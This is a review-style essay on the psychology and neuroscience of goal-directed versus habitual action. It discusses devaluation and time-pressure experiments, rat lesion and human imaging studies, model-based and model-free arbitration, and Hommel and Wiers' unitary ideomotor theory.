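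When people had little time to respond, the group with long practice pressed the old keys more often than the other group did. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. Random guessing can't explain the difference under time pressure, because the extra mistakes were the responses that people had practised.

Hardwick and colleagues conclude that the habit was present even when people's responses did not show it. In their account, the stimulus makes the practised response ready almost immediately, and a slower goal-directed process normally replaces it before the person moves. Experiments that give people plenty of time to respond would therefore fail to detect a habit that practice had strengthened.

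The result could also be explained by time pressure cutting goal-directed choice short. The participant wants to press the correct key and has learned two rules about which key that is. She has used the old rule thousands of times, so it comes to mind first. If she must respond before she remembers the new rule, she acts on an outdated belief to get something she still wants. More practice would make the old rule come to mind faster, so both explanations predict the difference between the groups.

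Planning can also become quick and easy, so a fast response is not necessarily a habit. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) used a task in which a demanding second task had previously impaired people's planning. After participants had practised, the second task no longer impaired their planning. An action can therefore be automatic in this sense and still depend on a prediction of its outcome.

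Swapping the correct keys changes what a person should do but not what they want, so experimenters have to combine time pressure with devaluation to learn whether it reveals insensitivity to reward. Rafei and colleagues did this with the 29 people who had learned about the coloured buildings, and compared them with 28 others who had the same six days of training but then learned a new rule. The stimulus appeared between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds before participants had to respond.

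In the group with the new rule, old responses were most common when people had less than half a second, and fell by about 28 percentage points when they had more than 1.1 seconds. The devaluation group had learned that one kind of picture was no longer wanted and that they should not respond to the buildings that led to it. Even with less than half a second, they held back on about 83 per cent of these trials. With more time, they pressed slightly more often for the devalued outcome, though much of the increase came from the two people who had done the opposite of their instructions.

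Participants who are short of time may also fail to press for reasons unrelated to the outcome's value. With less than half a second, they failed to respond on about 21 per cent of trials on which they should have pressed. Rafei and colleagues therefore calculated an index that takes account of this,

habit index = 1 − [P(press | valued) − P(press | devalued)].

An index of 0 means that a person always presses for the valued outcome and never for the devalued one, and an index of 1 means that she treats both the same. The index fell from about 0.38 at the shortest times to 0.32 at the longest. The corresponding index in the group with the new rule fell from about 0.50 to 0.10.

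Once corrected, the devaluation results agree with Hardwick's in direction, but the effect of time pressure was far smaller. If practised responses are normally ready within half a second and only deliberation holds them back, people should have pressed for the devalued outcome much more often than they did. They may have avoided this by working out in advance which buildings to ignore, so that they didn't have to think about outcomes on each trial. Rafei and colleagues also had no group with short training, so their experiment can't show whether practice caused the remaining mistakes.

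Much longer practice may be necessary. Rafei and colleagues describe work by Du and Haith in which extra practice made people fail to hold back a response under time pressure, but only when the responses used associations they had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

A habit may also slow a person down when she has to replace a practised response with a different one, even if she gets the answer right. Martínez-López and colleagues measured this delay and also counted how often the same people gave the old response under time pressure. The two measures did not correlate, so either at least one of them is imprecise or they measure different things.

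In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (published May 2026), Wagner, Frölich and colleagues trained 60 people to produce habitual sequences of actions while asking them to perform goal-directed actions that sometimes matched the sequence and sometimes conflicted with it. This design measures both kinds of control at once, so researchers don't have to infer one from the absence of the other.

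Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control in experimental and real-life settings*, tested the same idea in people's homes. Participants put a coloured cover on their front-door key and a different one on a similar key that did not open the door. After three or six weeks, they swapped the covers. Each time they came home over the next four days, they recorded whether they had taken the right key at once, hesitated, grabbed the wrong one or put the wrong one in the lock.

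People might eat popcorn after a large meal because they still want some, but this kind of explanation doesn't work for trying the wrong key in one's own front door, which nobody wants to do. Someone may still choose the wrong key because she has forgotten about the swap and thinks it is the right one. An experimenter could rule this out by asking her which colour is correct just before she reaches for her keys, but the question would remind her of the answer.

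## Brain circuits for goal-directed and habitual action, and what they show

Behavioural tests cannot easily distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, so neuroscientists have tried to separate the two in the brain. If one circuit lets the current value of an outcome guide an action and another lets a situation trigger it, damaging one should change devaluation results in the opposite direction from damaging the other. Experiments with rats show this pattern and remain the best evidence that the brain has two mechanisms, but whether actions also come in two kinds is a separate question.

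### Lesions in rats

In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau studied rats with damage to either the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex, two neighbouring areas of the frontal cortex. As in Adams's experiment, devaluing the food made undamaged rats press the lever less after short training but not after long training. Rats with prelimbic damage kept pressing for the devalued food even after short training, while rats with infralimbic damage still pressed less for it after long training.

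Henry Yin and colleagues found a similar pair of effects in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from the cortex. In 2004 they found that rats with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, stayed sensitive to devaluation after training that normally makes rats insensitive to it. In 2005 they reported that damage to the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, made rats insensitive both to devaluation and to contingency degradation, the test that bears on the belief criterion.

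| Damaged area | Effect of devaluation in rats without the damage | Effect in rats with the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex | Less pressing (short training) | No clear change |
| Infralimbic cortex | No clear change (long training) | Less pressing |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Less pressing | No clear change |
| Dorsolateral striatum | No clear change (habit-forming training) | Less pressing |

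The most informative cases are those where damage made rats more sensitive to devaluation. A rat might fail a devaluation test because the operation left it inattentive or slow to learn, but neither problem would help it pass. The rats with infralimbic or dorsolateral damage must still have been able to connect the lever with the food and the food with its new value.

In another experiment, Coutureau and Killcross left the infralimbic cortex intact during long training and then silenced it temporarily with a drug. The rats' pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. The rats therefore still knew about the food after long training, but the training had stopped that knowledge from controlling the lever press.

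Liljeholm, Dunne and O'Doherty, in *Differentiating neural systems mediating the acquisition vs. expression* (2015), use this research to draw a further distinction between forming a habit and carrying it out, which may depend on different brain areas. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum before training prevents a habit from forming, whereas silencing the infralimbic cortex after training disrupts an existing habit. Neurons in the infralimbic cortex also change their firing patterns very late in training, closely following the point at which behaviour becomes habitual.

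### Imaging in people

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. In the 2007 study by Valentin and colleagues, participants learned which actions earned which liquid foods, then consumed one food until they no longer wanted it. Activity in a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes was then weaker when they chose the action that had earned this food than when they chose the action for the other food. Later studies usually call this region the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

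Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty scanned participants during the three days of snack training. Activity increased over the training in the posterior putamen, a part of the striatum that researchers compare with the dorsolateral striatum in rats. Together, the two studies seemed to show the same division in people as in rats.

The rise in putamen activity may have little to do with habits. Liljeholm and colleagues point out that researchers who use long training to produce a habit can't separate habitual control from skilled performance. The same amount of practice did not reliably produce habits in the later snack experiments, which makes the problem worse.

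Liljeholm and colleagues tried to induce habits without long practice. They had 19 people look after four beakers of liquid on a screen. On each trial, one beaker emptied, an abstract symbol appeared, and the participant had to enter one of four key sequences to refill the beaker and stop losing points. In one condition, each sequence refilled a particular beaker. In the other, the symbol determined which sequence worked, so participants could not link a sequence to a beaker. Then the researchers changed the task so that leaving one beaker empty no longer lost points, but refilling it lost 0.1 points. They counted how often participants still tried to refill it.

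Activity in the inferior parietal lobule, at the side of the brain towards the back, predicted sensitivity to devaluation. The researchers also found a possible human counterpart of the rat's infralimbic cortex in the subgenual cortex. But they also linked insensitivity to the cerebellum and the ventral striatum, which the rat lesions would not lead one to expect. The condition meant to produce habits also gave participants less chance to learn what each action did, so their insensitivity, like that of rats on interval schedules, may reflect a missing belief about the action's effect rather than a habit.

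Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, measured brain activity when people mistakenly responded for devalued rewards. Participants learned to press left or right for pictures of fruit that earned points. The experimenters then announced, block by block, which fruits would now lose points, and showed each picture for 1.5 seconds. Participants showed more activity in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, and in the cerebellum when they responded for devalued fruit. Those who had shown more activity during training in the caudate, part of the striatum, and in two frontal areas later made fewer of these mistakes.

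These mistakes were rare, with the 23 participants making a median of five in 72 opportunities. Only those who made at least four could be included in the comparison of mistaken and correct responses. The mistakes were also slower, on average, than correct responses for fruit that still had value. One would expect them to be faster if a habit had simply produced the response before slower deliberation could finish. A habit could still have caused the mistakes if conflict between habitual and goal-directed tendencies slowed the response, but participants could also have made them because they were unsure which fruits had lost their value.

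Imaging can't show whether a region causes the behaviour that accompanies its activity. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) came closer to a lesion experiment by temporarily disrupting an area on the upper side of the frontal lobes. Disrupting it on the right side shifted people's choices from model-based towards model-free control. Disrupting it on the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity, who can hold less information in mind at once. This is good evidence that the area contributes to planning, but it may do so by supporting working memory, which people also need for other tasks, such as mental arithmetic. The experiment therefore does not identify a circuit reserved for goal-directed action.

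### How the brain might weigh two controllers

Hommel and Wiers cite *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) when they discuss separate brain activity. Participants made two choices in a row to reach coloured tokens. On some trials only one colour was worth money, and that colour could change from trial to trial, which favoured planning. On other trials every colour was worth money. The experimenters also varied how predictably a choice led to the next stage. When the next stage was close to random, a planner's predictions were of little use.

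Lee and colleagues proposed that the brain tracks how reliable each controller has been. The model-based controller predicts which state will come next. If a participant expects a left turn to lead to one picture and keeps seeing another, this controller's reliability falls. The model-free controller predicts how much reward will follow, and its reliability falls when rewards keep differing from its stored values. An arbitrator compares the two reliabilities and gives more weight to the more reliable one.

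Activity in two frontal areas, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked the reliability of each controller and the comparison between them. When the model-based controller had more weight, activity in these areas was also more negatively related to activity in areas that represent model-free values. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that the arbitrator may reduce the model-free system's influence when planning seems more reliable. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* reports a replication in which activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex most closely tracked the reliability of whichever controller was more reliable at the time.

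Although the model has two controllers, it does not divide choices into two kinds. Take the earlier example in which outcome X, earned by action A, falls from 10 to 0, while action B still earns 6. The planned value of A is now 0 and its stored value is still 10. If ω is the weight on planning, the combined values are

Q(A) = 10(1 − ω), Q(B) = 6.

With ω at 0.2, A is worth 8, and under the same exponential choice rule, with β at 0.5, the agent chooses A about 73 per cent of the time. With ω at 0.4 the two actions are equally attractive, and with ω at 0.6 the agent chooses A 27 per cent of the time, so its behaviour changes gradually as ω rises. But an agent that always takes the action with the higher combined value will fail the devaluation test with ω at 0.39 and pass with ω at 0.41. An experimenter who sees only passes and failures will find two groups, even if the weights vary smoothly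 and both controllers contribute to every choice.

Researchers looking for each controller separately in the brain have had mixed success. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* found a fairly clean split between two kinds of prediction error. Unexpected states were associated with activity in the insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and unexpected rewards with activity in the ventral striatum. But in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of prediction, model-based and model-free, although they had expected only model-free predictions. The proportions of the two matched the mixture that best explained people's choices. Reviewing such results, Doll, Simon and Daw called it puzzling that signs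 of planning seemed pervasive in regions previously thought to support model-free learning.

Blood-oxygen measurements combine the activity of many neurons, so a region with two separate populations could appear to carry a mixed signal. Recordings from single neurons can address this. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded from 661 neurons in two macaques performing a two-step task. They sampled two frontal regions, the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and two parts of the striatum, the caudate and the putamen.

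All four regions had neurons whose firing reflected model-based values but not model-free ones, including 24 per cent of the neurons in the putamen, which other researchers have linked to habits. All four also had neurons that reflected both kinds of value. These made up 18 per cent of neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and between 4 and 8 per cent in the other regions. Model-based signals were clearest in the anterior cingulate cortex and, to a lesser extent, the caudate. Both parts of the striatum, unlike the frontal regions, responded to current and past rewards as expected of a model-free prediction error. Miranda and colleagues conclude that the two controllers may well run in parallel but that their signals are "more richly intertwined" than researchers had expected.

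The monkeys had practised extensively, which may have encouraged planning or changed how their brains represented the task. Miranda and colleagues warn that choices can also look model-based when an animal has used a sophisticated model-free strategy, such as learning to recognise hidden states of the task and storing a value for each. The sated agent did something similar when it passed a devaluation test by looking up values for fullness.

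Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take planning for model-free learning. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed that a simulated agent that plans with a wrong model of the two-step task can appear to mix planning with model-free learning. People who received fuller instructions made choices that looked almost entirely model-based. A brain signal that matches the supposedly model-free part of someone's choices may therefore reflect planning based on a misunderstanding of the rules. Scanning cannot correct this error, because researchers use a model of the behaviour to calculate the values they look for in the brain.

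### Food cues after a meal

Hommel and Wiers also helped run an imaging study that found separate circuits. *Dissociable corticostriatal circuits underlie goal-directed versus cue-elicited habitual food seeking after satiation* (Van Steenbergen, Watson and colleagues, 2017) used a version of the popcorn and chocolate experiment, with Smarties (sugar-coated chocolates) as the chocolate and patterns as the cues. After learning the keys and the cues, participants watched a television show while trying to eat 100 grams of one food. In the scanner, they could press either key as much as they liked, sometimes with a pattern in the background.

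Without a pattern, participants tended to press more for the food they had not eaten, although this fell just short of significance (p = 0.084). Those whose desire for the eaten food had fallen more preferred the other food more strongly (r = 0.54). With a pattern on the screen, participants favoured the food it signalled, whether or not they had eaten it, as in the earlier experiment.

On trials without a pattern, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was higher when participants favoured the food they still wanted than when they favoured the other. On trials with a pattern, activity in the posterior putamen differed according to whether they followed it. Anatomical scans partly supported this division. People with stronger estimated connections between the caudate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex adjusted more to satiation, and people with more grey matter in the premotor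 cortex followed the patterns more.

The study was small, with 30 volunteers at the start and only 11 in the analysis of the putamen, partly because that analysis needed people whose presses had sometimes gone against a pattern. Van Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the imaging results met only a lenient statistical threshold. In a commentary, *Controlling food seeking in the presence of food cues* (2017), Baines argues that the anatomical results rule out both areas belonging to a single circuit. That seems too strong. The estimated connections between the putamen and the premotor cortex, which should have mattered for cue-driven behaviour, did not predict it. The connections that predicted adjustment to satiation were not significantly related to following the patterns, but the correlation was about 0.26. In a group of about 20 people, that is compatible with anything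 from a weak negative relation to a fairly strong positive one.

Even if the two areas do different jobs, the pattern may not have triggered a habit. Participants may instead have taken it as a sign of which food was available, as Tina Seabrooke and colleagues have argued about similar experiments. This is plausible in van Steenbergen's experiment because participants were told that only one of the two foods would be available on each trial.

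Suppose popcorn is worth 2 to someone who has just eaten plenty of it, and Smarties are worth 5. Without a pattern, she thinks each food is equally likely to be available, so the popcorn key is worth 1 and the Smarties key 2.5. The popcorn pattern makes her think there is an 80 per cent chance that popcorn is available and a 20 per cent chance that Smarties are. The popcorn key is now worth 1.6 and the Smarties key only 1, so she presses for popcorn. She has used her beliefs about availability and the current value of both foods.

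If the number of presses depends on the difference in value between the keys, the patterns for the eaten food and the other food should boost responding by similar amounts, as the example shows. Without a pattern, Smarties lead by 1.5. A Smarties pattern raises the lead to 3.6, and a popcorn pattern turns it into a deficit of 0.6, so each shifts the difference by 2.1. Van Steenbergen and colleagues found similar boosts but took them as a sign that responding was insensitive to value.

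The two explanations make different predictions when devaluation makes a food disgusting. If popcorn is worth −2 to her, no belief about its availability gives her a reason to press for it, but a response that ignores value should persist. Eder and Dignath found that cues no longer made people seek an outcome that had become aversive, which favours the inference account, at least for strong devaluation. Van Steenbergen and colleagues mention this study as an exception to the usual result.

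Van Steenbergen and colleagues think that the cue brings to mind the sensory features of the food, which then prompt the response. On this view, the response depends on a representation of the outcome but not on the outcome's value, so it differs from a habit in which the situation directly triggers a movement. The scans may have separated two ways of using information about an outcome.

### Self-chosen and cued actions

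Researchers have also looked for separate brain areas by comparing actions that people choose for themselves with actions that a cue specifies. This comparison doesn't separate goal-directed actions from habits, as devaluation tests are meant to do. A driver who brakes at a red light responds to a cue, but does so to avoid a crash. Someone who reaches for his phone whenever he feels bored acts without any external cue, but may be acting from habit.

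The pre-supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain's midline, is more active when people choose freely between two movements than when they follow a cue. Many researchers took this as a sign of a separate pathway for voluntary action. In *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action*, Nachev, Wydell and colleagues (2007) object that the two conditions are "very poorly equated". Without a cue, people still decide on some basis, but the experimenter can't see what it is. More possible actions also compete, and nothing favours one of them, so there is more conflict to resolve.

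Nachev and colleagues tested a woman whose surgeons had removed her right pre-supplementary motor area along with a tumour. An arrow showed her which hand to use, and on some trials a second signal meant she had to switch hands. She needed more time to cancel a movement of her left hand than one of her right, and none of the ten control participants showed this difference. The difference was much smaller when she only had to stop, without making another movement, and her simple reactions were normal. This is good evidence that the area helps to resolve competition between actions, but not that this is all it does. In the group's earlier scanning experiment, free choice and conflict activated two separate spots within the area. These spots might carry out different processes, as Nachev and colleagues allow, or the same process on different material.

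In *Medial frontal cortex*, Passingham, Bengtsson and Lau (2010) defend the idea that the medial frontal cortex is specialised for self-generated action. They accept that the usual comparison between free choice and responding to a cue has four possible confounds. People who choose freely may try to be unpredictable, and so have to remember their last few moves. Responding to a cue may become routine. Free choice may involve more conflict, and the conditions that lead to an action may be more complex.

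Their best reply comes from lesions in monkeys. After surgeons removed the supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas, monkeys rarely started a movement on their own but moved fairly normally when a tone cued them. They also made no more errors than usual in a task in which colours showed which movement to make. Damage to the lateral premotor cortex severely impaired performance on the colour task but had little effect on how often the monkeys moved on their own. The monkeys were free to move whenever they liked, so the need to remember a random sequence cannot explain the result.

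*Dissociating self-generated volition from externally-generated motivation*, by Morris, Norbury and colleagues (2020), is a behavioural study, without brain scanning, that sometimes comes up in this debate. In one condition, 26 people accepted or refused offers of money for a set number of button presses. In the other, they set the largest number of presses they would make for each amount. They were willing to do less work when they had to name the amount themselves. A second experiment, using mental arithmetic, gave a similar result for how much money people needed to start. Both conditions paid money for effort, so the result does not separate goal-directed actions from habits. Answering yes or no is also easier than choosing a point on a scale. Morris and colleagues write that there is little convincing imaging evidence for separate neural mechanisms. They put more weight on evidence from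 patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. These patients have difficulty starting actions on their own but can perform complex tasks when prompted.

### From separate circuits to separate kinds of action

The inference from brain circuits to kinds of action seems to go as follows.

1. Actions need some brain areas to follow the current value of their outcomes, and need others to persist when that value falls.
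2. The brain therefore has two separate mechanisms for controlling action.
3. Each action comes from one mechanism or the other.
4. Every action therefore belongs to one of two kinds.

The evidence that goal-directed and habitual action depend on different brain areas is strong in rats and weaker in people. The rat experiments show a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs goal-directed action but spares habits, and damage to another area does the opposite. This is much better evidence than the first result alone, because goal-directed action may be harder than habit, and any brain damage might affect it first. That explanation can't account for damage that impairs habits but spares goal-directed action.

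Even so, a double dissociation doesn't prove two separate systems exist. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut tested this with an artificial neural network that had learned to link written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse. Yet the network used both sets of connections for every word, with no part reserved for either kind. Concrete words had meanings with more features, so they relied more on the connections that helped the network settle on a complete meaning.

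The same can happen when a single process chooses actions by adding up several influences. Suppose a rat's tendency to press is the sum of 6 from the familiar situation and 4 from the current value of the food. Devaluation removes the 4, so the tendency drops from 10 to 6, a fall of 40 per cent. If a lesion has already removed the influence of the situation, devaluation reduces the tendency from 4 to 0. If a lesion has instead removed the influence of the food's value, the tendency stays at 6. The first lesion therefore makes the rat more sensitive to devaluation, and the second makes it less sensitive.

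The example contains two separable influences, and the rat lesions are good evidence for them. The lesions are weaker evidence for two complete routes from situation to action, each able to select a response without the other. Finding that each route could operate alone would help to establish that there are two, as would finding that they could prepare different responses at the same time.

The claim that each action comes from only one mechanism has much less support. Dickinson and Perez, who defend the distinction, hold that both systems add to the same response. Lee and colleagues' arbitrator assigns a weight to each controller. The overtrained rats became sensitive to devaluation when a drug silenced their infralimbic cortex, so they must have had both mechanisms available all along. Much of the best evidence for two mechanisms is therefore also evidence against assigning each action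 to just one of them.

### Whether the categories would multiply

Hommel and Wiers raise another objection. Different motives depend on different information, which the brain probably doesn't store in one place, so a person who eats popcorn for its taste will show different brain activity from someone who eats it for company. If every such difference established a new category of action control, they argue, there would be as many categories as there are motives.

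This is a convincing objection to relying on brain activity alone. Two goal-directed actions can activate different areas because one is for food and the other for approval. Researchers have proposed many pairs of systems. A monkey study published in November 2025, *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, lists arbitration between model-based and model-free learning, between habits and goal-directed control, and between competing strategies for complex tasks, among others. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* adds a division between learning from other people and learning from one's own experience. The area it identified for weighing these two overlaps with the one Lee and colleagues found, which suggests that the brain may use some of the same machinery to arbitrate between many different pairs of systems.

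Defenders of the two systems can reply that the rat lesions show more than a difference in activity, because the damage changed the rats' behavior in a specific way. In these experiments, rats with and without damage worked for the same food, so a difference in motive does not obviously explain the results. Experimenters can test whether damage to the dorsomedial striatum removes the desire for food, leaving only other reasons to press, by offering the devalued food directly. If a rat refuses the food but keeps pressing the lever that earned it, its desire has changed, but that desire does not influence its lever pressing.

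This reply removes many of the unwanted categories but still leaves more than two, because lesions also distinguish forming a habit from carrying one out, and starting a movement unprompted from responding to a colour. In the 2025 study, monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on learning which action was rewarded than on learning which picture was rewarded. Even this causal evidence is ambiguous, because the researchers note that the damage may not have impaired the process that arbitrates between the two strategies. Relying on pictures may take more effort, and the monkeys may have chosen the easier strategy.

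A long list of mechanisms is a problem only if each mechanism has to define a class of actions. In vision, damage to one part of the brain can impair the perception of colour, and damage to another can impair the perception of motion, but we don't divide the things we see into coloured objects and moving ones. A red bus driving past engages both mechanisms. Similarly, a woman may stop at her usual bakery partly because she has reached the corner and partly because she would like a croissant.

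It would be reasonable to divide actions into two classes if one mechanism usually had full control, so that the weights on planning clustered near 0 and 1. As the example with X and Y shows, weights that vary smoothly can still produce two groups when people simply take the better option, so the two clusters of people in Pool and colleagues' snack experiment are not enough to show that the weights themselves cluster. To test that, researchers would have to vary the value of an outcome in small steps and measure how much each person's choices changed at each step. They would also have to repeat the test with the same people in other settings, because a weight that changes with time pressure or surroundings describes how someone acted on one occasion, not a permanent class of action.

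## Definitions of goal-directed action that do not rest on reward

Hommel and Wiers define goal-directed action by how people select it, not by what its outcome is now worth to them. In their unitary model, people select every action through the same process, whether an observer would call it deliberate or habitual. They also reject the common compromise of a scale from automatic to intentional, because researchers have not agreed on how to place actions on it. *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) develops the model into a fuller theory, named for the idea that goals guide intentional actions through criteria.

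### How people select an action

The theory starts from the ideomotor idea that people control their actions by anticipating the effects. Selection works as follows.

1. A child moves her hand and happens to close it around a cup. She feels the grip and sees the cup move. Her memory links these effects to the motor pattern that produced them, and the resulting record is an event file. It can also include the setting, her mood and how easy the movement was.
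2. Later she wants to pick up a cup. Features such as "grasp" and "cup" become active and serve as selection criteria, which favour actions that have those features.
3. The criteria activate every event file that contains matching features. These files compete, and the best match usually wins.
4. The winning file activates its motor pattern. Its stored effects also serve as a prediction, which she can compare with what happens.

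Hommel and Eder (2024) point out in *Modern Ideomotor Theory of Goal-Directed Action is not What You Think* that people can learn an action's effects without practice, whether from a single experience, by imitating others or from verbal instructions.

Hommel and Wiers illustrate selection with a person who has grasped cups with the right hand, the left hand and the right foot. They give no numbers, but counting the criteria each option matches shows how the options compete. Suppose that using the right hand was successful, fast and easy, using the left hand was successful but slow and awkward, and using the foot was unsuccessful, slow and awkward.

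| Active criteria | Right hand | Left hand | Right foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grasp, cup, successful | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Grasp, cup, successful, fast, easy | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If a person only wants to grasp something, using the right hand, the left hand or a foot matches the goal equally well, and the choice is random. If they want to grasp a cup successfully, either hand matches better than the foot. If they are also tired or in a hurry, the right hand matches best. People with vague goals should therefore behave more variably than people with specific ones.

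People can also change how strictly they apply their criteria, which Hommel and Wiers call metacontrol. The influence of the criteria and the competition between event files are both strong in a persistent state and weaker in a flexible one. As a rough illustration, suppose the probability of an action is proportional to e^(km), where m is the number of criteria it matches and k is how strictly the person applies them. With all five criteria active and k at 2, he uses his right hand about 98 per cent of the time. With k at 0.5, he uses it about 63 per cent of the time, his left hand 23 per cent and his foot 14 per cent. Hommel and Wiers suggest that rewards for good performance make people more persistent, while a good mood unrelated to performance makes them more flexible and more distractible.

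The criteria can come from several sources at once. A growling stomach may activate "edible" and "tasty", a wish for company may activate "with friends", and an experimenter's instruction may activate "left". Hommel therefore doubts that people usually pursue one coherent goal. He thinks that what we call a goal is a collection of criteria that may conflict, and that any feature that is active enough can serve as one of them.

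### Belief without desire

Hommel and Wiers keep the belief criterion, because people can select an action by its effects only if they have learned what those effects are. They drop the desire criterion, at least in its traditional form, because they think people act from several motives and seek information as well as external rewards. Hunger and other desires still influence which action a person selects, but an action can be goal-directed even if the person does not currently want its outcome. It only has to satisfy some criterion that the person holds.

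This makes the definition much broader. Hommel and Eder cite experiments in which a stimulus resembling an action's effect made people more ready to perform the action, even when the effect was something unpleasant, such as a painful electric shock. These experiments support the idea that representations of effects can prompt actions. But if someone performed an action only because a stimulus had brought its painful effect to mind, it would be odd to say that her goal was to receive a shock.

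Hommel acknowledges that anticipation is not enough to make an action goal-directed, since a person could anticipate the outcome of an action triggered by a stimulus. One of his reasons for adding selection criteria is that people behave differently in the same situation, for example by eating more when they are hungry. However, the model-free agent that stored separate values for hunger and fullness would do the same. Behaviour that varies with a person's needs is therefore compatible with selection by criteria but does not show that it occurs.

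Hommel and Eder's version of the theory drops external reward as the test of desire, but it still needs wanted effects, and so something close to desire, to explain what people do. They describe the goal of pressing a light switch as a change from darkness to light, which explains why people don't plan to press it when the light is already on. They also say that people choose the change that best fits their needs and preferences. The difference between a dark room and a lit one gives someone a reason to act only if she prefers the light.

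### Responses that need a prepared goal

Some of the best evidence for the unitary model comes from responses that psychologists had considered automatic. In a Simon task, participants press a left or right key according to a feature of a stimulus, such as its colour. They usually respond faster when the stimulus appears on the same side as the correct key, although its location is irrelevant. Many researchers concluded that a stimulus on the left automatically activates the left hand.

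Hommel describes a 1998 experiment by Valle-Inclán and Redondo that tested whether a stimulus activates the hand on its own side when no task has been prepared. Participants responded to red and green circles while the researchers recorded the lateralised readiness potential, a difference in electrical activity between the two sides of the brain that indicates which hand a person is preparing to move. In one condition, participants learned which colour went with which key before the circle appeared. The circle then activated the hand on its own side, even when the other hand was correct. In the other, the circle appeared before participants knew the rule, and it did not activate the hand on its side.

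Hommel and Wiers cite a similar result from 1965. People usually find it easier to respond on the same side as a stimulus than on the opposite side, but in the 1965 study this advantage disappeared when people learned which side to use only after seeing the stimulus. Hommel concludes that a goal prepares people to respond automatically. The idea goes back to Exner, who argued in 1879 that people get ready for a task by turning themselves into an automatic system before the first stimulus arrives. Woodworth later called the result of this preparation a "prepared reflex".

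Hommel also notes that people who answer a Stroop task by pressing keys may mistakenly press the key for the colour the word names. They are very unlikely to say the word aloud, although reading it is the stronger habit. Their goal of pressing keys apparently limits which mistakes they can make.

These findings are good evidence against the idea that a stimulus triggers the same response regardless of what a person is trying to do, but weaker evidence that each response serves a goal. In Valle-Inclán and Redondo's experiment, the circle activated the wrong hand whenever it appeared on the wrong side, which did not help participants press the correct key. Preparing for the task made this tendency possible, but it then occurred whether or not it was useful.

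The experiment also used instructions that participants had just received, whereas habit theorists are more interested in actions that people have repeated in the same place for months. A familiar kitchen might prepare someone to reach for the kettle without first adopting a goal, much as the instructions prepared participants to press keys.

### What still falls outside the definition

Hommel and Wiers suggest that all human behaviour studied so far is goal-directed. If so, the term may no longer exclude anything, although it probably still excludes the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps below a patient's kneecap, the patient's leg kicks, but the patient has not selected the kick by anticipating its effects. Similarly, Hommel treats a person's first accidental grasp of a cup as a movement and not an action, because the person does not yet know what effects the movement will have.

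A protective blink keeps dust out of the eye, so it satisfies a criterion that almost everyone holds, avoiding pain. If satisfying a criterion were enough to make a movement goal-directed, the blink would be goal-directed. To exclude it, Hommel and Wiers would have to require in their definition that the criterion helped to select the movement.

Hommel is more willing to count tics as intentional. He revives William Carpenter's nineteenth-century suggestion that the mechanism behind ordinary actions also produces some apparently pathological spasms and tics, but from ideas that are inappropriate or too dependent on context. On this view, Hommel writes, "all behavior might be intentional, but some intentions may be less functional than others".

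A man's shoulder might jerk during a meeting while he is trying to sit still. If he jerks it because he expects relief from an unpleasant feeling, the movement meets both the belief and the desire criteria. If he wants nothing that the movement brings, it fails the desire criterion. Hommel's account drops this criterion, so both movements could be intentional if an active representation of their effects selected them. The account therefore loses a distinction that the man himself might care about.

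Slips are harder to classify. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he turns towards an open one. Hommel would probably answer that the professor wanted to get into the building quickly and easily, and that the old door still matched these criteria best in his memory.

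That answer gives his walk a goal but does not fully explain his choice of door, because only the open door would have served that goal by letting him in. To explain why he chose the other, Hommel has to add that past experience influenced the choice more than recent knowledge did, which is much the same as what a habit theorist would say.

Practised skills fit the unitary model more easily. A fast typist still wants particular words to appear on the screen, and Hommel would say she uses familiar finger movements because they are fast and efficient. If someone asked her to put accuracy above everything else, a familiar but incorrect movement should lose its advantage. Hommel makes the same prediction about Lewin's example of a door handle that has to go up instead of down. But skill and habit are hard to separate, and *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive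 disorder* describes the relation between them as unresolved.

The definition therefore excludes reflexes and movements whose effects people have not learned, but it includes almost all the actions that psychologists suspect are habits. Hommel and Wiers can accept this because they do not want to divide those actions into two kinds. However, an action such as the professor's walk could be goal-directed in their sense even if a habit theorist is right that it no longer depends on the value of its outcome.

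### What would count against the theory

Hommel predicts that people will not say "red" on seeing the word RED without a relevant task. He also proposes a test involving curiosity, in which experimenters make new information more important in one task than in another. It would be a problem for his theory if this had no effect on how people processed new information, or if a circle activated one hand before participants had adopted any relevant task.

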